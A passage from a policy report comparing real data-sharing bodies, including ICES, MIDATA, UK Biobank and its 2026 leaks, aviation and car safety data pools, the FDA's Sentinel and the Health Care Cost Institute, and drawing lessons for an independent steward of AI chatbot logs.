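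*Data Trust Research*, a set of notes on Canadian data bodies from about 2019, quotes the relevant section. A prescribed entity may receive records to analyse the health system's management, evaluation, monitoring, planning or resource allocation. The commissioner must first approve its privacy practices, and reviews them every three years. The manual for these reviews is 141 pages long and covers topics including security, staff training and what happens when an employee leaves. ICES passed its 2017 review with some recommendations.

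ICES keeps its own copy of the data under a written agreement with each supplier. Most of the core records come under an agreement with the provincial health ministry. They usually arrive with a name, date of birth or health card number. ICES replaces these with a code that is the same for that person in every dataset, so researchers can follow a heart attack patient from the ambulance to the pharmacy and check five years later whether the patient is still alive. Researchers see only the coded version, and the data stay on a closed computer system in Toronto.

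The code makes this research possible, but it could also help someone identify a patient, just as AOL's user numbers helped people identify searchers. ICES relies on controlling who can use the system as well as removing names.

Because the law does not require individual consent, ICES avoids the main weakness of volunteer collections. Every resident who has been eligible for public health care has a code, so researchers can draw a random sample or look for a rare side effect across the province.

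| Body | Legal form | Who supplied data | Who governed | Who paid | Data moved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Data Trust | Non-profit working through contracts (planned) | Anyone with sensors in the area (planned) | Five-member board (planned) | Applicants, through fees (planned) | None | Sidewalk Labs dropped it in October 2019 |
| Wildlife pilot | Undecided | Holders of wildlife images and recordings (planned) | No trustees | Office for Artificial Intelligence | None through a trust | Ended with a study in March 2019 |
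| Food waste pilot | Undecided | Food businesses (planned) | No trustees | Office for Artificial Intelligence | None through a trust | Ended with a study in March 2019 |
| Greenwich pilot | Undecided | Parking and heating sensors (planned) | No trustees | Innovate UK, a government funding agency | None through a trust | Ended with a study in March 2019 |
| ICES | Non-profit corporation with statutory status | Mainly the health ministry | Its board, with privacy reviews by the commissioner | Mainly the health ministry | Coded health records for the whole province | Still operating |

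### Why ICES lasted

Legal authority, the obvious difference, can be only part of the explanation, because ICES was already 12 years old when Ontario passed the health privacy law. The relevant section of the law also permits holders of records to disclose them to ICES but does not require it. It does remove a reason to refuse, since a hospital that shares records with ICES knows that it is acting legally. A developer that wanted to give chat logs to a steward would have no such assurance in most countries.

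The supply of data seems more important. Ontario's health ministry pays for most medical care, so it needs records of that care whether or not anyone does research, and ICES gets a copy. The Greenwich pilot, by contrast, depended partly on new sensors, and the Urban Data Trust depended on a neighbourhood that had not been built.

*Data Trust Research* describes two other Canadian bodies that fit this pattern. Ontario's Smart Metering Entity holds hourly electricity readings from nearly five million meters, because local power companies need them to bill their customers. The First Nations Information Governance Centre runs its own surveys of First Nations communities, so it doesn't have to persuade another organisation to hand over the results. It charges researchers for access to the detailed records and forbids commercial use.

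AI developers also collect their logs for everyday purposes, so a steward, unlike the British pilots, would not have to create the data. But it would have difficulty finding a developer as willing to supply data as the health ministry was.

Steady funding also helped. ICES's research papers routinely acknowledge an annual grant from the ministry, whereas the British pilots had funding for a few months. However, the ministry has kept funding ICES partly because it uses the research, so the funding may be as much a result of the institute's success as a cause of it.

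A defined use is probably necessary, but it is not enough on its own. Sidewalk Labs wanted its trust to balance the public interest against innovation, and the commissioner complained that nobody had defined the public interest. The wildlife pilot had a much clearer purpose, helping border officers recognise smuggled animals, yet it still ended as a study. ICES had both a clear purpose and a supplier that wanted the answers. That combination is the most plausible reason it lasted, although one surviving project is not enough to separate one cause from another.

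The same combination gives the ministry a lot of power over ICES. The ministry supplies most of the core data, pays an annual grant and runs the health system that ICES evaluates. The commissioner reviews how ICES protects patients, but those reviews do not guarantee that ICES can publish a study the ministry dislikes. A steward that got both its logs and its budget from an AI developer would have the same weakness, and the developer would have more to lose from bad results than the ministry does.

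## Data cooperatives and UK Biobank

If Ontario's health ministry stopped sending records to ICES, the institute's data would soon be out of date. A steward can avoid depending on one supplier by collecting data directly from the people the data describes. Many chatbot users have a legal right to export their chats, and a driver who works through Uber can let another app read her account. Neither method requires the company to sign an agreement. The company can still make exports difficult or block the other app, but it would be obstructing its own customers or workers, which is harder to defend than turning down a researcher.

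The disadvantage is that a steward has to recruit contributors one at a time, whereas a developer has logs from all its users, and the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Contributors can also supply only the data they can see. For example, a driver knows what she earned from a trip, but not how the app decided to offer it to her.

### MIDATA

Researchers at ETH Zürich and Bern University of Applied Sciences founded MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative, in 2015. In *How Private Individuals Maintain Privacy and Govern Their Own Health Data Cooperative*, Gille and Vayena compare it to a bank. People open an account, deposit copies of their data and decide who may use them. MIDATA encrypts the data, and only law enforcement can open an account's data without the holder's permission.

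MIDATA's ethics committee must first approve a study, and its review covers how the project will protect privacy. Each account holder then decides whether to release data to that study, and decides again for the next one.

Having a MIDATA account does not give a person a vote. Swiss residents can become members for 40 francs, and members vote at a general assembly, which elects the management, the auditor and the ethics committee and can close the cooperative down. Many of the people whose data MIDATA holds may therefore have no say in running it. Votes are also cheap, since a company could pay the fees of 1,000 sympathetic residents for 40,000 francs.

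The company could use those votes to elect an ethics committee that turned down studies critical of it, though it still couldn't get any account holder's data without that person's agreement. An AI developer would probably find such a committee more useful than the data, since it already has its users' chats and would mainly want to stop others from studying them.

MIDATA has recruited users through research apps. Bern University of Applied Sciences and University Hospital Zurich launched Ally Science, which combines pollen allergy symptoms with location data. Users have to open a MIDATA account, and 8,100 had registered by July 2018. Most of them presumably signed up to track their hay fever rather than to take part in governing the cooperative. Another app, MitrendS, follows the neurological symptoms of people with multiple sclerosis.

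A sample of 8,100 is respectable for an allergy study, but it is only about one Swiss resident in a thousand. By the 3/n rule, finding no case of a harm among 8,100 randomly chosen people would rule out only rates above about 4 in 10,000. If half of them declined to take part, the limit would rise to about 7 in 10,000. Asking permission for every study gives contributors a lot of control, but it also shrinks an already small sample.

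Under MIDATA's statutes, organisations that use the data pay the cooperative, not the people who contribute the data, and the cooperative spends the income on its own aims. Gille and Vayena describe this plan at an early stage and give no amounts, so it is unclear whether research fees cover the costs. Membership fees could not contribute much, since even if all 8,100 allergy app users had joined, they would have paid 324,000 francs in total. The two founding universities developed the software, which must have saved the cooperative a lot of money.

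MIDATA was still operating in 2026. Its *My Data* page mentions a February New York Times article in which Zoë Hitzig suggested that a trust or cooperative could control AI users' data, with MIDATA as an example. MIDATA's statutes cover "personal data of any kind", so in principle someone could already deposit a ChatGPT export there, though persuading enough people to do so would be harder.

### Driver's Seat

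Driver's Seat, a cooperative based in Portland, Oregon, collected data from people who drove or delivered for companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. It started in 2019, according to the DRK Foundation, an American charity. Drivers opened its app at the start of a shift. The Rockefeller Foundation says the app connected, with their permission, to their accounts with those companies and logged their time, miles and pay. Drivers could then see which hours and companies had paid best, and how their earnings compared with other drivers'.

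The cooperative did not charge drivers for this. It planned to earn money by selling analysis of the pooled data to local and state governments, which wanted to know more about congestion and pollution but could not get the companies' records. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* reported in June 2021 that the cooperative was already selling aggregate data to municipalities. Drivers who became members could share in any profit and serve on the elected board.

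The two halves of this plan needed very different amounts of data. A driver could learn something from her own records and those of a few dozen colleagues. A city measuring congestion needed data on most of the trips on its streets, or at least a representative sample, and volunteers could not easily provide either. Any city with the power to demand records from Uber would also have had little reason to buy a partial copy.

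Driver's Seat showed that workers could collect this kind of data without the companies' help. Co-founder Hays Witt told the Mozilla Foundation, which helped fund the cooperative, that some drivers changed which companies they worked for after seeing the data. But neither Mozilla nor DRK gives figures for data sales or for how much more the drivers earned. In 2022 the cooperative planned to expand into three new markets and hire its own engineers.

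By March 2024 it seems to have stopped, or nearly stopped. The Platform Co-op Directory, which lists cooperatives that run digital platforms, described its launch and progress in the past tense, gave its membership as ten and described it as being in a phase of "reflection and introspection". The directory lists funding and competition for market share as its challenges, but gives no date or reason for closing. It is also unclear what happened to the drivers' records and the software.

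Members of a data cooperative should know what will happen to their data if the money runs out. The founders can decide at the start whether it will be deleted, returned or passed to a named successor. Without such a rule, a failed cooperative's archive could end up in a sale like Character.AI's.

### When members lose their own software

A cooperative can also lose control of its technology while still operating. This happened to the Drivers Cooperative in New York, which is a ride-hailing company rather than a data cooperative. Tortorici (2026), in *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, found that the cooperative and its app separated between October 2023 and June 2024.

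The app cost nearly $50,000 a month to develop and maintain, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying its drivers. Drivers wanted to spend less on an app that lost them trips, while the engineers expected market rates. The cooperative eventually stopped paying for a Google service that the app needed, and its drivers took work through another company's dispatch system. The engineers still controlled the code. They and the cooperative's former president kept improving it through a new company and offered it to drivers in other cities. The New York cooperative had reconnected with its app by September 2025.

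The engineers at a data cooperative might control its archive as well as its code. Members would then formally own the data, but a few people would control access to it. MIDATA publishes its software under an open licence, which gives it some protection because another team could run the software. Encryption should also limit what a departing team could read, but the cooperative would still need money to hire new engineers.

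### How UK Biobank works

UK Biobank gives its contributors much less control, but it is far larger. It is a British charity that recruited 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave samples and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. They cannot vote on who runs the charity, although some sit on an advisory group and anyone can withdraw without giving a reason.

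UK Biobank's participants consented once to health research in the public interest, so an approved researcher can study the whole group without asking each person again. By the 3/n rule, finding no case of a harm among 500,000 randomly chosen people would rule out rates above 6 in a million. UK Biobank's volunteers are not a random sample, but its size shows how much larger a collection can be when people don't have to approve every study.

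According to a June report by UK Biobank (2026), its board includes representatives of its main funders: Wellcome, the Medical Research Council, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Researchers also pay for access, and the company that provides its cloud servers donates storage credits. An AI steward would have to be careful about accepting such credits, because several large cloud companies also develop AI.

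Universities and companies anywhere in the world can apply for access on the same terms. UK Biobank checks the researchers and the project, and their institution signs a three-year agreement to keep the data secure, not share them, and delete them at the end. Researchers receive records with names, addresses and NHS numbers removed.

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded those records to their own computers. UK Biobank opened an online research platform in 2021 but did not require most new projects to use it until 2024. By then, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. In June 2026, about 700 institutions with expired agreements had still not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. ICES avoided this problem by keeping its data on a closed system.

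### The leaks of 2026

Some of the copies had already leaked. Scientists often publish the code behind a paper, and some had accidentally included participants' records. In March 2026 The Guardian reported on the exposed records, which covered more than 400,000 people. A reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only the person's month and year of birth and details of a major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

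Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, reassured participants there was no evidence that anyone had been "unwillingly identified". The reporter's test did not contradict this, because the volunteer had cooperated. But a relative or colleague might know the same facts about a participant who had not cooperated.

A month later, on 14 April, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered figures that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000.

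UK Biobank traced the listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. The platform was supposed to let researchers download their results but not the underlying records. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the records and exported them as results, which was possible because nobody checked what left the platform. It has not fully explained the third case.

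UK Biobank had a service searching the internet for leaks, but it had missed the listings. The charity also relied on the company that ran its platform for logs of what users had done there, and warned that those logs might be incomplete. A steward that approves researchers carefully still needs its own reliable logs to see what they do afterwards.

How much data reached buyers is disputed. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that no data were sold. This is hard to confirm because UK Biobank relied heavily on accounts from the hospitals and could not verify them independently. Even if nobody bought data through Xianyu, copies could have leaked in other ways. medConfidential (2026), a medical privacy group, argues that detailed NHS data, questionnaires and summaries of genetic data have all leaked, and that the June report does not tell participants this.

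The episode also showed that the charity put the government and its own board ahead of participants in a crisis. UK Biobank briefed a government minister on 20 April and its full board a day later. Participants could not learn of the listings until 23 April, when another minister told Parliament. UK Biobank sent them emails and letters between 28 April and 7 May, and found that people were angriest about hearing the news from the media first.

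By 22 May, only 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or about one in 2,700 of those whom UK Biobank could contact. Earlier reports about researchers in China had led to 166 withdrawals. Most participants may have accepted the charity's explanation, but withdrawing was also a weak remedy because it could not guarantee the deletion of copies that researchers had already downloaded.

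UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Some of them missed deadlines for theses and conferences. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that a security firm had cleared the platform, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies responsible for NHS data.

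Before the leak, UK Biobank was developing software to check every export for participants' records, and planned to introduce it in early 2027. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Exports from a chat archive would probably be harder to check than exports of health data, because a researcher may have a good reason to quote a conversation. A closure of several months would also be more damaging to an AI steward, since developers could release new models while outsiders could not examine how people used them.

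### Votes, purpose and money

| | MIDATA | Driver's Seat | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit cooperative | Driver-owned cooperative | Charity |
| Known size | 8,100 users of one app (2018) | 10 members (2024) | 500,000 volunteers |
| Who can vote | Residents who pay 40 francs | Drivers who become members | No participants |
| Contributors' control over use | Consent to each study | Permission to collect their data | One broad consent, with a right to withdraw |
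| Money | Fees from data users and members | Grants and data sales | Five main funders and researchers' fees |
| Latest known status | Operating in 2026 | Apparently inactive by March 2024 | Operating, but its platform was still closed in mid-November 2026 |

Steady funding seems to have mattered most to these stewards' survival. UK Biobank could recruit for years before any researcher used its data, and it survived a serious breach because its funders did not depend on selling access. Driver's Seat had an elected board and a product that drivers found useful, but it needed grants until governments bought enough data. MIDATA, however, has lasted more than a decade without a comparable group of funders, probably by staying small and working closely with universities and hospitals.

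Member votes have not really been tested as a defence against outside control. No company appears to have tried to take over MIDATA, and if one did, the rule that account holders must approve each study would protect their data better than an election. Votes did not save Driver's Seat. At UK Biobank, they might have helped by letting participants demand earlier limits on downloads or remove trustees who had been slow to act.

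UK Biobank's charitable purpose limits its data to health research in the public interest, and the charity can ban institutions that break its rules. But the charity did not check exports despite this purpose, and its reminders did not ensure that researchers deleted their old copies. People can also disagree about which uses serve the public. Thirty-one people withdrew after press reports that insurance companies had used the data.

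None of the three needed a technology company's permission to collect its data, which probably did more for their independence than any vote or statement of purpose. UK Biobank is less independent of the state, because NHS bodies supply its participants' medical records. NHS England would not let GP records onto the platform until there were checks on exports. That condition was sensible, and it might have prevented the Xianyu listings if UK Biobank had applied it to all its data at once.

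UK Biobank also lets its funders sit on its board. The conflict of interest is limited because these funders are medical charities and public research bodies, which have little to lose if a study finds that a drug or a habit is harmful. AI developers on the board of a steward that studied their products would have much more to lose from findings of harm.

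## Safety data pools in aviation, cars and medicines

US airlines and carmakers help govern the bodies that study their safety data. Airlines send flight recordings to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and carmakers send it details of the vehicles they have sold. In medicine, insurers and health care organisations run the drug regulator's queries on their own patient records. These are the closest working precedents for a steward of AI logs, because rival organisations contribute and an outsider combines the results. But airlines and carmakers agreed to contribute only on terms that restrict publication and punishment.

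### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA does not regulate pilots and cannot punish them. The FAA still pays for the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

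Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file reports. The form has a strip at the top for the person's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may phone the person to clarify the report. They then stamp the strip with the date and mail it back, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. They also remove names from the text and remove or generalize dates, times and other details that could identify the writer. Anyone can search the resulting database online.

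The FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, unless the report describes an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional, the writer filed within ten days, and the FAA has not found the writer in violation in the previous five years. The returned strip proves that the writer filed.

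NASA warns that the number of reports on a subject in its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not show how often it happens. A report can reveal a danger nobody had thought of, but measuring how often that danger occurs takes data from ordinary flights. Similarly, the number of donated chats on a subject does not show how common it is.

### How ASIAS pools flight data

The FAA and the airlines set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007 to provide that. Its two main confidential sources are digital data from aircraft recorders and written reports that employees make to their own airline and the FAA. The reports come through a separate no-reprisal scheme, in which a review committee decides whether to accept each one, according to AIN's *FAA-Industry Safety Program Needs Work, DOT Says* (2009). MITRE combines both sources with radar tracks, weather records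 and ASRS reports, so an analyst can see what the aircraft did and what the crew thought was happening.

Airlines remove crew and company names before sending data to ASIAS. Under the principles on ASIAS's *About* pages, each airline still owns its data, and other members cannot open it. In the terms used for AI logs, this arrangement is copy custody. MITRE counts 46 participating airlines, which cover over 99% of US airline operations. Joining is free, and AviationPros' *PRISM ARMOR Enters Strategic Relationship with The MITRE Corporation, Joins ASIAS* names the FAA as the funder.

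*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes an executive board in charge of the system that included several FAA offices, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. The board approved every analysis and passed the findings to joint government and industry teams, which decided whether anyone should act. It has since become the US Aviation Safety Team, which has one chair from industry and one from the FAA.

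The first study began with a rise in false or overcautious terrain warnings in Northern California. Analysts used the pooled data to find other places with the same problem, and the joint airline safety team adopted three safety measures. In Denver, an analysis led to a new approach path for one runway in 2022, after what ASIAS describes as a decade of work on collision risk. But such results were rare at first. Five of the 76 safety measures the airline team identified between 2007 and the 2013 audit resulted from ASIAS's confidential data.

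### What the FAA may not do with the data

ASIAS may use its data only to find and reduce dangers across the whole system, never to punish. In practice, this keeps the data from most FAA staff. At the time of the 2013 audit, the agency had about 70 accounts for the confidential data, and inspectors who oversee individual airlines generally could not see it.

In the auditors' survey, 74% of the 292 inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS said that national trends would improve their oversight. An inspector could then check whether a problem common to one type of aircraft was also present at the airline they oversaw. The FAA had promised to start sharing trends by the end of 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. A follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still did not have them.

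The public sees even less, because US law lets the FAA exempt voluntarily supplied safety information from freedom-of-information requests. Under the eCFR, the official collection of federal rules, this secrecy does not settle whether the FAA can use the information for enforcement. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed indefinite secrecy for material that companies give the new team, with exceptions that include possible crimes, falsified records and reckless conduct.

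The proposal would also cover reports on whether a company had adopted a safety measure the team recommended, so passengers might never learn that their airline had ignored one. The FAA argues that companies would otherwise stop contributing. That is plausible, but it means the companies' ability to leave limits what can be published.

### Gaps, delays and a collision

MITRE cannot make an airline send complete data. In 2013 one airline captured only about 60–75% of its monthly flight data because it lacked the staff to download the rest. Flight-recorder data covered about 41% of airline operations, and ASIAS had no such data for some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. MITRE could identify many of these faults but could only ask the airlines to fix them.

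The studies were also slow. By January 2013, more than five years after the launch, ASIAS had completed seven in-depth studies. The 2021 audit found that the FAA still had no robust way to prioritize requests. The agency also did not expect to have the full ability to predict risks until 2025, although it had earlier planned for 2018.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Flying* magazine reported a preliminary count of over 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft there in a little over three years, 85 of them extremely close. ASIAS gave the first estimates of such encounters to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that later estimates conflicted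 with the first ones, so the total is uncertain.

The board's findings do not depend on the exact number. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA had not analysed or acted on the available data well enough, and had ignored warnings from local controllers. In its final report, as quoted by FedScoop, the board also blamed "limited access to and use of" data about close encounters. An outsider might have spotted the danger if the data had been easier to obtain, but the controllers had already spotted it and the helicopter route still wasn't moved.

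### PARTS and automatic brakes

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), copied ASIAS for cars in 2018. In the resulting Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), carmakers tell MITRE which safety features each vehicle has. NHTSA's *PARTS* page lists 13 carmakers that have contributed, including Tesla, and gives their combined share of new US vehicle sales as about 90%.

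The study that PARTS completed in January 2025 examined whether automatic emergency braking reduces how often a car runs into the one in front. It used data from nine carmakers on 98 million vehicles, which MITRE matched by vehicle identification number to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

Because people may drive newer cars more or less than older ones, researchers usually compare the crashes that the braking feature might prevent with a control group of crashes that it could not, such as being hit from behind. If cars without the feature hit another car 100 times for every 100 times they were hit, and cars with it did so 51 times, the feature would have cut such crashes by 49%. PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) reports that 49% reduction, which grew from 46% in models from 2015–2017 to 52% in those from 2021–2023. A later study used vehicles' actual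 mileage instead and found a 50% reduction, so the method seems sound.

The police reports are a major strength because a carmaker can't leave out a crash it wants to hide. It could still misreport which cars had the feature, but that would be easier to check.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions in which automatic braking might work less well. Cars with the system were overrepresented in front-to-rear crashes on curves and wintry roads, and among older drivers. These findings are useful leads for investigation, but the study could not show whether the system was faulty, or even switched on. It covered vehicles built by July 2023 and crashes up to September 2023, and was published in August 2026, almost three years after its data ended. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced its main model several times.

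PARTS publishes results for a type of vehicle only if at least three carmakers contributed models, and it doesn't name them in the results, so a buyer can't find out whose brakes work best. Each carmaker privately receives a comparison of its own cars with the average. The regulator gets only the combined results, although its parent department, the Department of Transportation, pays for the whole programme.

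Every member has one vote, and nothing goes ahead unless all agree. In principle, a carmaker could block a study of a feature it knew to be faulty, and NHTSA could block one designed to flatter the industry. There is no public record of how often either has happened, and a carmaker that expected a veto might never propose the study. Members may also leave whenever they like. The insurer UnitedHealthcare left a different pool when it stopped supplying data to the Health Care Cost Institute, a research body that pools insurance claims.

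### One query through Sentinel

Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor medicines, leaves the data where they are. Suppose the FDA suspects that a new diabetes drug causes pancreatitis:

1. The FDA and Sentinel's operations centre turn the suspicion into a precise study. They decide who counts as a new user of the drug, which diagnosis codes count as pancreatitis, how long to follow each patient, and which older drug to use for comparison.
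2. The centre writes one program and sends it to the data partners, which are insurers and other health care organisations.
3. Each partner has already converted its records into a common format, so the same program works everywhere. The partner runs it on its own computers.
4. The partners send back de-identified results, such as the number of new users and cases by age group.
5. The centre combines the results. The FDA may then change the drug's label, ask for another study or do nothing.

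The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* gives privacy and security as the reasons for this design. The partners collect the records for everyday care and billing, and each controls who can see its own. Rival insurers don't have to reveal their customers to each other, and there is no central store of records for a thief to attack. Partners also know the quirks of their own records, and may know, for instance, that a sudden drop in diagnoses came from a change of billing software.

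The Sentinel Initiative counts 405 million patients with at least one day of both medical and drug coverage. This exceeds the population of the United States, partly because people who change insurers may be counted more than once. New data are currently coming in for 138.7 million patients.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 ordered the FDA to build such a system, according to DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System*. The Act did not require insurers to join, so the FDA relies on paid contracts. This arrangement protects Sentinel from drug companies, which supply none of the records, but leaves it dependent on one agency's budget. Citeline's *US FDA's Sentinel System Strives To Stay Ahead Of Its Own Success* reported that the FDA was delaying the next round of contracts to digest what it had learned.

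The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that 123 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to "regulatory actions or discussion", roughly a dozen a year. This count includes studies that contributed only to discussion, so the number that changed a decision must be smaller.

Sentinel has historically relied on insurance claims, which record that a doctor billed for a test but often not what the test found. In 2019 the FDA commissioned a network that adds detailed health records. According to BWH Clinical & Research News' *Improving the Surveillance of Medical Product Safety* (2024), the network took five years to build and covers over 25 million patients at six sites. Researchers can easily repeat a question when the data share a common format, but they can't answer one that needs details nobody recorded.

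| | ASRS | ASIAS | PARTS | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies data | Aviation workers | Airlines, other operators and government | Carmakers and police | Insurers and health care organisations |
| Who holds them | NASA | MITRE | MITRE | Each data partner |
| Who decides what to study | NASA | A joint government and industry board | All members, by consensus | The FDA |
| Who pays | FAA | FAA | Department of Transportation | FDA |
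| What the public sees | De-identified reports | What the board releases | Combined results | Published studies |

### Who holds the evidence

The Center for Humane Technology wants AI developers to share a query system like Sentinel's. The technical design transfers well to AI, but the incentives are very different. Sentinel's data partners do not make the drugs, so an insurer has little reason to hide a drug's side effects and may even save money if doctors stop prescribing it. An AI developer that answered a query about harm would be supplying evidence against its own product. ASIAS is a closer comparison in this respect, because airlines hand over records of their own mistakes in exchange for secrecy and a promise not to punish.

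The work could also be divided as it is in PARTS. Developers would supply only the facts that they alone know, such as which model version and safety features an account had on a given day. Evidence of harm would come from other sources, such as hospitals or fraud reports. But PARTS can link its sources because every car has an identification number that the police write down. Hospitals don't record patients' chatbot accounts, and linking an account to a hospital record would intrude on privacy far more than linking a car to its crash report.

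### Definitions and the number of contributors

Members of a pool need to count the same things. This is relatively easy for alarms set off by an aircraft's own equipment, but much harder for written reports. The airlines filed their reports under inconsistent categories, so MITRE had to translate the categories into a common set and use software to reclassify the reports. In the Washington investigation, even estimates of the distance between two aircraft conflicted.

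"Encouraged a delusion" is much vaguer than "flew too close". Sentinel benefits from the standard diagnosis codes that doctors and insurers were already using for billing. A steward could write a definition, have several experts label the same sample of chats, and measure how often they agreed before sending the question to every developer. It would have to retest the classifier whenever the models or their users changed.

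The small number of AI developers creates a different problem, because a developer can use the pool's average to infer its rivals' rates. Suppose three developers contribute equal samples, and the pool publishes an average of 3 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations. A developer with a rate of 1 can work out that its two rivals average 4. If there were only two contributors, it would know that its rival's rate was 5. With 46 airlines, the same subtraction reveals very little about any one airline.

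PARTS's rule of three carmakers would prevent the second case, but it could also stop a steward from publishing anything about a product that only two companies offer. If the steward combines developers' results, the public won't learn which chatbot is more dangerous. A steward that intends to hold developers to account would have to name them publicly, which ASIAS and PARTS promise their members not to do.

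### Immunity and private text

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects a person who made an honest mistake. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a confidential channel for developers' employees, run by a body that cannot punish the people who report. An engineer could report that a safety filter had been off for a weekend without first asking the company's lawyers. The channel would not need access to usage logs, but it would miss any fault that no employee had noticed. Removing the engineer's name might not be enough to hide their identity, because there are few developers and the company could probably guess who knew.

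Giving immunity to a company is harder to justify than giving it to a pilot. A pilot who descends too early risks dying in a crash, whereas a developer may profit from a chatbot that keeps vulnerable people talking. If companies could escape penalties by contributing logs, they might submit logs that show a fault and leave it unfixed. A better approach would be to set limits like those in ASRS. A regulator could waive the fine for a first, unintentional fault that the developer reports within ten days, while keeping the power to order a repair and to act on deliberate or repeated faults.

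A regulator's promise would still not stop customers, or families like the Raines, from suing the developer, so developers would probably also want to keep the steward's findings out of court. Excluding those findings would deprive injured users of evidence that the steward was set up to find. A narrower rule could protect discussions between the steward and a developer but leave the original logs and the published findings available to courts.

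Chatbot conversations are also more sensitive than aviation safety reports. A pilot writes an ASRS report, usually about one flight, for strangers to read, and trained analysts remove identifying details before it becomes public. Chatbot users expect privacy, often write about their health or families, and haven't chosen to report anything. They also produce too many conversations for any team of analysts to read. If a steward copied the aviation schemes' exception for crimes, it might have to pass a user's confession to the police, although the user had never agreed to the exchange that a pilot makes by filing a report.

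ASIAS avoids some of the privacy risk by having airlines remove identifying details before they share data. If AI developers did the same, they would also control what the steward could see. The steward would need to compare a random sample of originals with the redacted versions, under strict supervision, to check that developers had removed only users' identities and not evidence of their own mistakes.

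## Company data shared with researchers by agreement

The data pools for aviation and cars have a regulator among their organisers, which gives companies a reason to stay. The Health Care Cost Institute and Social Science One, which tried to give outside researchers access to company data, had no regulator behind them and depended on companies that could stop cooperating.

### The Health Care Cost Institute

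When American hospitals bill private insurers, they send claims, and the insurers' records of these claims show the prices the two sides negotiated, which both long kept secret. The Health Care Cost Institute, a non-profit founded in 2011, collects claims from competing insurers so that researchers can study them. UnitedHealthcare, Aetna, Humana and Kaiser Permanente supplied data under contract and paid for the launch, though an academic economist, Martin Gaynor, was the board's first chair. The institute held its own copy of the claims, which covered nearly 50 million people, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Payer Roundup—UnitedHealthcare leaves Health Care Cost Institute*.

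According to the Star Tribune, an influential 2015 study used the data and found that places such as Rochester, Minnesota, could look efficient in Medicare, the public programme for older people, but not for patients with private insurance.

In early 2019 UnitedHealthcare decided to stop contributing claims data to HCCI. In *UnitedHealthcare to stop sharing claims data with HCCI*, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the company was reviewing its research partnerships, as many companies were doing to get ahead of security and privacy risks. United told the Star Tribune that it was focusing on other research partnerships, including one between its subsidiary Optum and the Mayo Clinic, where it presumably had more say.

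The institute and its research partners could keep using United's old claims through 2022, but they would get no new ones. Losing a large contributor shrinks the sample and can also distort price trends. Suppose United's patients made up 40% of the pool and paid $900 on average for a scan, while everyone else paid $1,000. The average would be $960 with United and $1,000 without it, so scans would seem to have become about 4% more expensive although no price had changed. Researchers could avoid this by removing United from the earlier years as well, but they would then be studying a smaller part of the market.

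The institute recovered when Blue Health Intelligence, which pools claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, agreed to contribute data. The replacement worked because many American insurers hold similar records. A steward that lost OpenAI as a contributor could not fill the gap with another company's logs, because those logs would not show how ChatGPT behaves.

The American Hospital Association, a lobby group, thinks United had been using its data as leverage well before it left. According to AHA (2021), emails between the company and academics showed it trading data for favourable coverage and indicated "a similar arrangement" with the institute. The association is hardly neutral, because researchers who study claims often blame hospitals for high prices, and the association was opposing a United acquisition at the time. In its other example, which is easier to assess, insurers gave claims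 to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on the written condition that nobody compare prices between health plans. RAND could therefore study what hospitals charged but not which insurer paid the highest prices.

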